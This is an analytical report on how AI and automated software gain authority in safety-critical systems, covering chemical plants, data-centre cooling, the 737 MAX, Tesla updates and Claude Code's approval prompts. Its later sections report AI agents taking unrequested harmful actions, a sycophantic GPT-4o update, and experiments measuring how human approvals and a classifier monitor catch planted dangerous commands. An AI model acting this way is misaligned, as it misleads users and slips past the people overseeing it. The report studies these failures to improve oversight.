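Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, argues that analysts should treat AI as a source of dependent failures from the start, and suggests estimating a model's failure probability separately for each range of inputs. Separate estimates would suit an optimiser because its errors may cluster in unusual conditions, when the alarm matters most. But the paper is a proposal, and its table of failure probabilities is an empty template.

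### From advice to direct control

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres, which human operators checked and applied. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators found this too much work and asked whether the same energy savings were possible without it. By August 2018, the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

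Every five minutes, the optimiser read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of possible settings, and discarded those that broke its safety limits or had uncertain predictions. It sent the best remaining settings from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against a separate set of limits. Operators could switch the cooling to conventional rules at any time.

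This was a planned extension of command authority, with safeguards designed for it. Google also kept the software within a narrow range, and reported that its efficiency gain rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. The company said it would widen that range as the technology matured, but did not explain what assessment each widening would need. Its account is now eight years old and may not describe how Google cools its data centres today.

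*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's earlier claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy was criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It is unclear whether the software used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions earn the highest score over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source, but Luo and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind or Google, describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

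In their three-month trials at a university and a mixed-use commercial building, the software and a conventional controller ran the chillers on alternate days. The chillers used 9% and 13% less energy, respectively, under the software. The software always had to obey 59 limits on its own actions. Another 24 limits applied to results such as temperatures, which it could only predict. It sometimes broke these, at a rate comparable to the conventional controller's. The building's control system also ran its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it on.

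Writing down the limits was the hard part, because facility managers could recognise a violation when they saw one but had never needed to list every limit in a form that software could use. An optimiser can breach any limit left off the list. In an office building this may make rooms too warm for an afternoon, and Luo and colleagues could tolerate small violations. But some of a chemical plant's unwritten limits may keep the process away from its alarm thresholds.

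The best-documented chemical case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Conventional automation had failed to control two of its valves well, so operators adjusted them about every 15 minutes. The control company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning model on a simulator of the plant. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that for six months the model only gave advice, and operators manually entered the settings they accepted. The model then controlled the valves by itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023, and by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years.

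This system has more direct authority than one that only adjusts setpoints, because it positions the valves itself. To compensate, engineers limited it with fixed rules and left the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns active. Operators can switch it off and return to conventional control. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

That is good practice, but it leaves open whether the barriers are still as independent as the plant's original risk analysis assumed. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff said they were not worried about AI control, partly because the plant had safety instrumentation. The instrumentation is a reason for confidence only if the AI does not trigger it more often than the analysis allowed. One staff member also recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask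 whether they could stop the AI. If operators feel they need permission, an off switch offers less protection than it seems to. The operators later became comfortable with the system, and staff put its reliability at "100%", a figure that no finite test could establish.

ENEOS wants to extend the technology to polymerisation, the next stage of production, which its staff expect to be difficult. The technology's record on the distillation column would be weak evidence there, since the process and its hazards are different.

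Yokogawa has also moved to a larger plant. In October 2025, Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reported that several of Yokogawa's AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. The implementation was still under detailed evaluation at the time. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports early reductions of 10–15% in the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in electricity use.

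These deployments are still exceptions in the research literature. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) examined 28 studies of control methods. Eighteen tested their method only in simulation, and five tested it on physical hardware or in a working facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) likewise describes reinforcement learning in full-scale data centres as at an early stage. Commercial use may be further ahead. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports that operators increasingly use AI for cooling, but warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve.

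### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. This report refers to the document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), as CISA's *Principles*, after the American cybersecurity agency listed first among its authors.

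The introduction names "safety-process bypasses" as one of the significant risks of AI in these settings. The document mostly explains this risk as a security problem, in which someone manipulates an AI's data, model or software to get round safety measures. But in the worked calculation, the optimiser defeated the alarm with no attacker involved. Other parts of the guidance cover risks closer to that case: models can become less accurate as a plant changes, false alarms can distract operators, and an AI system creates new ways for the whole plant to fail. CISA asks operators to add these failures to their existing safety procedures, which would be a good time to redo the layer calculation.

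According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false information. This advice does not cover the Yokkaichi controller or Google's cooling software, which work with numerical measurements. It would cover a chatbot that tells an operator whether to ignore an alarm, though it may be hard to say when a summary of the plant's condition becomes a safety decision.

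The agencies also want plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and recommend that a person must step in at certain points, for example when a safety threshold or an alternative sensor shows something unusual. If the AI's performance drops too far, the plant should return to conventional or manual control. Requiring a person to approve every action would be hard to sustain. Google's operators had that role and asked to be relieved of it. Requiring intervention only at a few well-chosen points is less work for operators and more likely to last.

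A plant can acquire AI without deciding to, because suppliers now build models into industrial devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. The guidance advises buyers to require suppliers to give details of AI features in their contracts, provide a list of software components, and tell them if the AI proves capable of giving bad advice or taking the wrong action. It also advises buyers to keep control over when AI features are on. These requests are sensible, but a small water utility may have little power to impose them on a large supplier.

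To keep attackers out, CISA recommends sending plant data to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to the plant, and using one-way transfers where data must pass to business networks. A strict one-way link suits systems that only monitor or advise, but it would stop an optimiser from controlling anything, because its commands need a path into the plant. Google's 2018 system had such a path, protected by checks at the data centre.

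It limits command authority but does little to limit effective authority, because a program with read-only access can still lead managers to postpone a valve test. The guidance gives a fictional example of AI that predicts when a generator will need maintenance, and lists only the risk that staff might replace equipment too early. For a safety device, replacing or testing it too late is more dangerous.

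### Whether tighter control makes a plant safer

There is a serious case that these systems reduce risk overall. A controller that holds the process steady should cause fewer alarms and shutdowns. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the Yokkaichi model kept liquid levels stable through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and removed the need for manual inputs, each of which was a chance for human error. Bridges and colleagues point out that restarts carry their own risk, which the plant also avoids when it avoids a needless shutdown.

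The AI may even make the layers more independent. At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust the valves and also respond when something went wrong. Chambers says this double role is a problem for LOPA, because one tired or mistaken person can defeat both layers. He describes how the industry relied on operators both to fill fuel tanks and to prevent overfilling until the 2005 fire at the Buncefield depot in England, which engulfed 20 large tanks. After the fire, the industry added an electromechanical final layer. Buncefield did not involve AI, but the same reasoning applies. If software takes over the valves and has no influence on the alarms, the operator becomes a more independent check, provided they keep the skill to act.

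Whether an optimiser makes the plant safer depends partly on how managers use the reduction in variation. Suppose the alarm value is 10 units above the setpoint and the level normally has a standard deviation of 2.5 units, so the alarm is four standard deviations away. An optimiser halves the standard deviation to 1.25 units. If the setpoint stays where it is, routine alarms almost disappear. If managers move it 5 units closer to the alarm value, the gap is again four standard deviations, and routine alarms are about as common as before. Moving it another 1.25 units closer would increase the time spent above the alarm value about fortyfold, if the variation follows a normal distribution.

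Rare, large disturbances are worse. A pump failure that raises the level by 7 units would once have stayed below the alarm, but after the 5-unit move it goes well past it. Months of smooth operation would not reveal this risk. The case for tighter control is therefore convincing where the plant keeps its old margins, but much weaker where the savings come from reducing them. The 40% cut in steam use at Yokkaichi came from better use of waste heat, so large savings do not always require thinner margins.

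The public accident record is too limited to settle the question. The published accounts of the Yokkaichi and Google systems come mainly from the companies involved, and they report savings and stability but not the number of demands on safety systems. Four years without an accident at one column is also very weak evidence, because even at the worked example's higher rate of 0.005 accidents a year, the chance of seeing none in that time is 98%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0001 would take about 30,000 accident-free plant-years.

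Demands are easier to measure. Ten plants running for four years would see about 4 disturbances at a rate of 0.1 per plant per year and about 20 at a rate of 0.5, a difference large enough to notice. Bridges and colleagues would count any event that reaches the last one or two protection layers as a near miss. They estimate that plants should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident or other loss, and that the industry currently reports about two.

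## Software updates that enlarge a function after its assessment

Google planned to widen the range of its cooling software but did not explain what it would assess before each step. The best publicly documented case of such a step going wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. The software central to both crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules and contained no AI.

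Boeing enlarged MCAS during development, not through an update to aircraft already in service. The change came about a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified the aircraft in March 2017. It still shows how a function can outgrow its assessment, because Boeing assessed a small version first and did not fully update the assessment when the function grew.

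### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted further forward and higher on the wings. These engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In one required test, a turn at high speed, the control column's resistance slackened as pilots pulled back, but FAA rules require it to change smoothly. Boeing added MCAS to correct this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

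The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The first version of MCAS activated only at higher speeds and only when the angle of attack and the G-force were both high, which rarely happens on airline flights. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

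Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved a version of MCAS that worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the previous limit. An aircraft can approach a stall slowly without unusual G-force, so G-force could no longer serve as a second check. According to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, the change left MCAS relying mainly on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

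About three hours after the meeting began, a Boeing pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on their control wheels, but it moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the angle-of-attack reading was still high (NTSB, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, 2019). Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so the movements could add up. If the pilots reversed 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations, as far as a single uncorrected activation would have moved it.

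The adjacent safety function was the pilots' ability to recover from a dive, which depended on the same stabiliser. Boeing's requirements prohibited MCAS from interfering with dive recovery.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them. These sensors sit outside the fuselage near the nose, where birds and boarding bridges can damage them. CNN counted at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and the aircraft later went into service with that vulnerability.

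Boeing had already put a more limited version of MCAS on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the control column.

### The assumed four seconds

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false MCAS activation and respond correctly within about four seconds. This followed FAA guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found no studies to support those times. The three-second figure dates from the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Airline pilots, unlike test pilots, also don't know in advance which fault is coming.

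MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds it would move:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected pilots to overcome that easily. A pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face the full 2.5 degrees, whereas under the old limit a single activation would have stopped at 0.6 degrees however slow the response. The change therefore made safety depend much more on how quickly the pilot responded.

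Boeing had evidence that pilots might need more than four seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot, working with a colleague, responded in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

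One slow response is weak evidence about pilots in general. Boeing's documents also describe a runaway that continued until the pilot reacted, so the stabiliser may have moved further than it could in one MCAS activation. But repeated activations could produce a similar result, and the evidence for a four-second response was no stronger.

The assumed response time also affected how much proof Boeing had to provide. Aviation engineers classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the more severe classes need stronger safeguards. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* identifies the four-second estimate as one reason. The rating did not oblige Boeing to use more than one sensor. According to the Indonesian investigators, whom AirInsight quotes, it also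 did not require a more rigorous analysis of failures.

For less common flight conditions, Boeing rated the failure "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. Its calculation took credit for the aircraft being in those conditions only one-thousandth of the time:

required failure probability = 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

The system itself then had to meet a target of only 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not the industry's standard approach. As with protection layers in a chemical plant, multiplying the two probabilities works only if they are independent, but a stabiliser that pushes an aircraft into a dive can itself create the unusual conditions.

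### What Boeing and the FAA reassessed

Aviation Week reports that Boeing did not rerun its safety assessments for the enlarged MCAS, which is broadly right. However, according to the NTSB, pilots did recheck the hazard ratings in a simulator after the March 2016 change, and Boeing left them unchanged. The tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that might cause it. Such a fault also makes the control column shake and triggers airspeed and altitude warnings, so the simulator pilots had a much easier problem to diagnose.

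The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment, both intended for the regulator, to describe the expansion to lower speeds. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2019), Indonesian investigators found that the new limit allowed much more stabiliser movement than the original safety assessment had specified.

A revised hazard assessment in 2016 concluded that the event would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, according to an inspector general's report described by The Columbian. Another internal analysis identified a failed angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic, but Boeing judged this acceptable because it considered it extremely unlikely. Boeing did not send that analysis to the FAA and was not required to.

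In June 2016, a test pilot noticed that the enlarged MCAS was working against his adjustments. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Two days later, participants in a meeting decided that MCAS needed no redesign to deal with a faulty sensor.

Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range on numerous occasions, and that FAA staff saw the enlarged system in test flights. According to AIN (2020), the inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. Telling some staff about the change did not amount to an assessment of it. In 2013, Boeing employees had agreed to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an existing system, because calling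 it new might have a "greater certification and training impact".

The FAA said it did not require another assessment because the MCAS change "did not affect the most critical phase of flight", which it considered to be high-speed cruise. According to AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*, a spokesman added that larger control movements are often necessary at lower speeds. AFP (2019) carried the same statement, and a source told AFP that an internal FAA review had not concluded that Boeing intentionally misled the FAA.

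Slower air exerts less force on the stabiliser, which justifies a larger movement when MCAS activates correctly. This reasoning does not cover false activation, which could happen during an ordinary climb because MCAS responded to the sensor reading rather than the aircraft's true angle. An assessment focused on the change's intended purpose could easily miss this. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the FAA has since adopted a policy of treating key changes to flight controls as "major".

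### The crashes and the redesign

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered most of these movements but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They cut power to the stabiliser's motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

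On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew also cut power to the stabiliser motor. But the stabiliser was already far out of position, and the force of the air made the manual wheel hard to turn. The crew switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived.

The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Pilots had formal priority over MCAS on all three flights, but this protected the aircraft on only one.

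In November 2020, the FAA approved a redesign. Its own account, FAA (2020), describes the changes, and each cut back at least one of the four items of command authority:

| Change | Item reduced | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both angle-of-attack sensors | Conditions | One faulty sensor cannot activate MCAS |
| One activation per high-angle event | Conditions | MCAS cannot act again until the angle has returned to low |
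| Limit on stabiliser commands | Range | Pilots keep enough control through the elevator, the movable surface on the stabiliser |
| Monitor comparing the two flight computers | Priority | The monitor can shut down an erroneous stabiliser command |

The actuator stayed the same. The limit on range strengthened the pilots' priority, because they could now control the aircraft with the column alone after a false activation. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed more training, but the FAA wanted a design in which safe flight no longer depended on how quickly a crew carried out such a procedure.

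The monitor came from a review that went further than the crashes required. Boeing at first concentrated on when MCAS activated and reset. When Boeing and the FAA examined the whole system, they found another computer fault, which was extremely unlikely but would have required the pilots to respond quickly. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report by independent experts, lists 11 items that Boeing or FAA offices had to resolve as a condition of the board's finding that the redesign was safe for a return to service. One required Boeing to explain an error in its analysis of a runaway stabiliser.

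### Cars updated over the air

Car manufacturers can change software in vehicles already on the road, often overnight. Recall reports filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, document several cases. The three discussed here involve Tesla, which adopted such updates early. They provide little evidence of how Tesla compares with other manufacturers.

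In October 2021, Tesla sent a new version of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driving aid that required supervision, to a limited group of owners. Within hours, drivers reported false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Tesla traced the problem to a break in communication between two chips. The break disrupted the neural networks that processed camera images, so the car misjudged the speed of nearby vehicles.

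Tesla's update was meant to improve a driving aid, but it unintentionally changed when an adjacent safety function, emergency braking, came on. The fault was in conventional software, but it acted through learned components. Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. In the others, it restored the previous version or switched off the collision warning and emergency braking until a correction was ready. It began sending out the correction the next day and filed a recall covering 11,704 cars within a week. NHTSA did not have to approve the original update, so the regulator's record begins after cars with the fault were on the road.

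In a second case, Tesla deliberately changed the same driving aid. From October 2020, an update let cars pass through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The system could do this only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the speed limit on every road into the junction was 30 mph or less. In January 2022, about 15 months after the release, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and remove the feature, following meetings with NHTSA. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature.

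The conditions show that Tesla had considered the risk, but most of them depended on the car's own perception. A full stop gives the driver and the system more time to notice a cyclist whom the cameras missed at first, so the feature weakened a safeguard against errors in the same system that decided when to activate the feature.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autosteer, its steering aid, could be inadequate. The remedy, another update, added warnings and checks. NHTSA opened an investigation into the remedy in April 2024, citing crashes in updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. An update that reduces authority can therefore need its own assessment.

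### How retraining can change decisions

The MCAS change raised a limit from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, which was easy to describe, although Boeing did not describe it well to the people who needed to know. The effect of retraining a neural network is harder to describe, because retraining can alter millions of weights at once and no single weight corresponds to a limit or a condition. The new model may accept the same inputs and produce the same kinds of output, and its release notes may mention only "improved detection".

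Retraining a perception model can change command authority even if nobody edits the rule that uses the model's output. Ford's emergency braking in the BlueCruise crashes required a confidence level of 5. If a manufacturer retrained such a system's perception model and the new model gave some distant vehicles a 4 instead of a 5, the system would brake less often under the same rule. It would brake more often if the new model gave a 5 to more harmless objects. The recall record does not show that Ford made such a change, but the example shows why engineers need to retest a threshold together with the model that supplies its input.

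Overall accuracy can hide these changes. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. For N test cases, the negative-flip rate is:

negative-flip rate = (number of cases right before and wrong now) / N

Suppose an old model is right on 9,500 of 10,000 cases. A new model corrects 300 of the 500 errors but gets wrong 200 cases that the old model got right. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but the negative-flip rate is 2% (200/10,000), and half of the new model's 400 errors are new.

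The new errors matter more if people have adapted to the old ones. For example, operators who know the old model's weaknesses might catch 80% of its 500 errors and miss 100. After the update, they might still catch 80% of the 200 remaining old errors but only 20% of the 200 new ones, because they have learned to trust the model in those cases. They would then miss 40 old errors and 160 new ones. The number of uncaught errors would double to 200, although the model makes 100 fewer errors. Effective authority would rise from 0.2 (100/500) to 0.5 (200/400).

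Flips may also cluster in particular conditions. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are night scenes and the old model got 900 of them right, an accuracy of 90%. If all 200 negative flips are at night and all 300 repairs are in daylight, night-time accuracy falls to 70% while overall accuracy rises. An average over all conditions could therefore support releasing an emergency-braking update that makes the car more dangerous after dark.

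*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reduce negative flips, which are cases the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. It gives extra weight during training to cases the old model had classified correctly. Negative flips also occur in language models, and *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) reported a training method that reduced them by up to 40% when moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2. These methods help, but some flips remain, and these may be in the cases that matter most.

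In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too ready to agree with users. OpenAI said that its automated evaluations and small user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured excessive agreement. Because the product's name and interface had not changed, a person who used the chatbot to check a risky plan had no obvious sign that it had become less likely to object.

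This was a change in general behaviour, and OpenAI did not report a negative-flip rate for it. Measuring the rate requires keeping the old model's answers and running both versions on the same cases, which is simple if the cases have known correct answers. Rare flips are harder to find. If an update breaks 1 case in 10,000, a random test of 10,000 cases has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a test of 30,000 has about a 5% chance. If engineers know which situations are dangerous, they can improve the odds by testing those more heavily than ordinary ones.

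### The case for fast updates

Reassessing every update thoroughly would also lead to deaths. The FAA's review of the redesigned MAX took more than 22 months and 60,000 hours of staff time. The FAA ran about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analyzed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. No regulator could do that for each monthly update to a car, and a manufacturer that expected such a review might put off small fixes.

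Delay was also part of the MAX disaster. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA decided that MCAS needed changing, according to Aviation Week. But they judged the risk too low to justify more than an order reminding pilots of the emergency procedure. The second crash came just over four months after the first, before the software repair was finished. A faster repair, or grounding the aircraft until the repair was ready, might have saved the 157 people who died in it.

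Tesla's 2021 correction is the best argument for fast updates. By 29 October, six days after the faulty release, more than 99.8% of the affected cars had the corrected software. A workshop recall would have left many cars braking unexpectedly for weeks. But the same fast update process had also delivered the fault, and one of the temporary measures left some drivers without automatic emergency braking.

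Restoring an earlier version that engineers have already assessed can be quick, but a new version that acts in more situations deserves a slower review. Restoring the earlier version works only if it is safe in the current system. Boeing could not simply have returned the MAX to the 0.6-degree version of MCAS, because that version had not solved the handling problem near a stall at low speed.

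## How operator habit turns advice into decisions

MCAS gained authority when Boeing's engineers changed it, but a component can also gain authority without being changed if the people who are supposed to check it start to check less. The nurse on the imaginary hospital ward did this, and the BlueCruise drivers who relied too much on the system are a real example.

Three processes can cause such a decline. Automation bias is a tendency to favour a system's output over evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite contradictory information, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. This bias can appear the first time someone uses a system. Complacency, a decline in checking, tends to grow while the system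 keeps getting things right. Deskilling is a loss of the ability to do the task unaided, so it should last for at least a while after the system is gone.

To stop a wrong output, a person has to look at it, recognise the error and act on that judgement. If each step has a probability, given the steps before it, then:

effective authority = 1 − (looks × recognises × acts)

If an operator's chances of looking, recognising an error, and acting on their own judgement are each 0.9, effective authority is 0.27. Complacency mainly lowers the first chance, deskilling the second, and automation bias the third. If the chance of looking falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, effective authority rises to about 0.6. The three problems also need different remedies. A refresher course, for example, does little for a nurse who no longer reads the labels.

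In practice the processes overlap. *Black Box Warning* cites work by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for any other information. Most experiments measure only the combined effect.

### The planted-command experiment

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated classifier the default for many users. The classifier blocks risky actions and allows the rest. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), included an experiment on how well people block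 risky actions themselves.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text in the prompt had changed.

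The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands they saw early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Every planted command was deliberately wrong, so the experiment comes close to measuring effective authority directly. Effective authority was 0.86 overall, rising from about 0.83 early in a session to about 0.95 after 50 prompts. Most of the problem was present from the start, and fatigue made it worse. Some testers may not have understood the command, while others may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage.

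Anthropic also compared the two reviewers on each command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943:

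classifier alone = 937 / 1,053 = 89.0%

classifier and tester = (937 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6%

Together, the person and the classifier have a catch rate about half a percentage point higher than the classifier alone and 76 points higher than the person alone.

The table also shows that these two protection layers were not independent. Testers refused 13.6% of all commands but only 5% of those the classifier missed (6 of 116). If the errors had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. A risk analyst who multiplied the two failure rates would have overestimated the protection testers added by more than a factor of two.

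This calculation assumes that people behave the same way whether or not a classifier is running. They might read more carefully if the classifier left them only a few prompts a day, or less carefully if they thought it had already checked. The experiment tested people and the classifier separately, so it cannot show which would happen.

The biggest weakness is the setting. The testers had no project or data of their own at stake, and a developer whose own database was in danger might look harder. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. The company also had an interest in the result, which supported the product change it was announcing. Sampling error is a minor concern,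 at about two percentage points either way on the 13.6%.

Some evidence from real work supports the experiment's result. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Because these users had something to lose, the comparison makes it less likely that the experiment's result came only from its artificial setting. It gives little indication of the size of the effect, though, because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

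### What users approve in their own projects

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. The 39% rejection rate for the agent's plans, about thirteen times the rate for individual commands, is more informative because it suggests that users are willing to say no.

Part of the gap arises because people reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. But a plan is also easier to judge, because it describes the work in ordinary language and the user knows what they wanted. A permission prompt may show only a short command to run a script, and the user would have to read the script to know what it does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that the agent chooses its commands as the task unfolds, so the user must judge both what a command will do and whether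 it belongs to the task.

Permission prompts also concern how the work is done, which users have mostly handed over to the AI. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not give enough information to judge the command; some reports fall into both groups. Damage reports cannot show how often approval prevents harm, but those 31 show that a careful user might not have been able to make an informed choice.

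Ignoring prompts can be reasonable. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes ten seconds. A user would spend about 28 hours reading prompts for every dangerous one. That may be a bad use of time when the work is easy to restore from a backup, but the same habit carries over to commands that nobody can undo.

Many users have made the habit permanent by writing allow-rules, which let Claude Code run matching commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had rules allowing any code in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched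 off altogether.

An allow-rule turns an agent's effective authority into command authority. The agent previously needed a click, which it nearly always got, and the rule removes that condition.

### Why experienced users interrupt more often

Checking also changes over months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a period when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

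Interruptions did not fall, as they should have if experienced users had simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse at the next prompt, while those who have switched the prompts off have to watch the work and interrupt when it goes wrong. The later report on expertise fits this account and shows that people who delegate more do not always understand less. When users seemed expert at the task, each of their instructions set off about twelve actions, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often.

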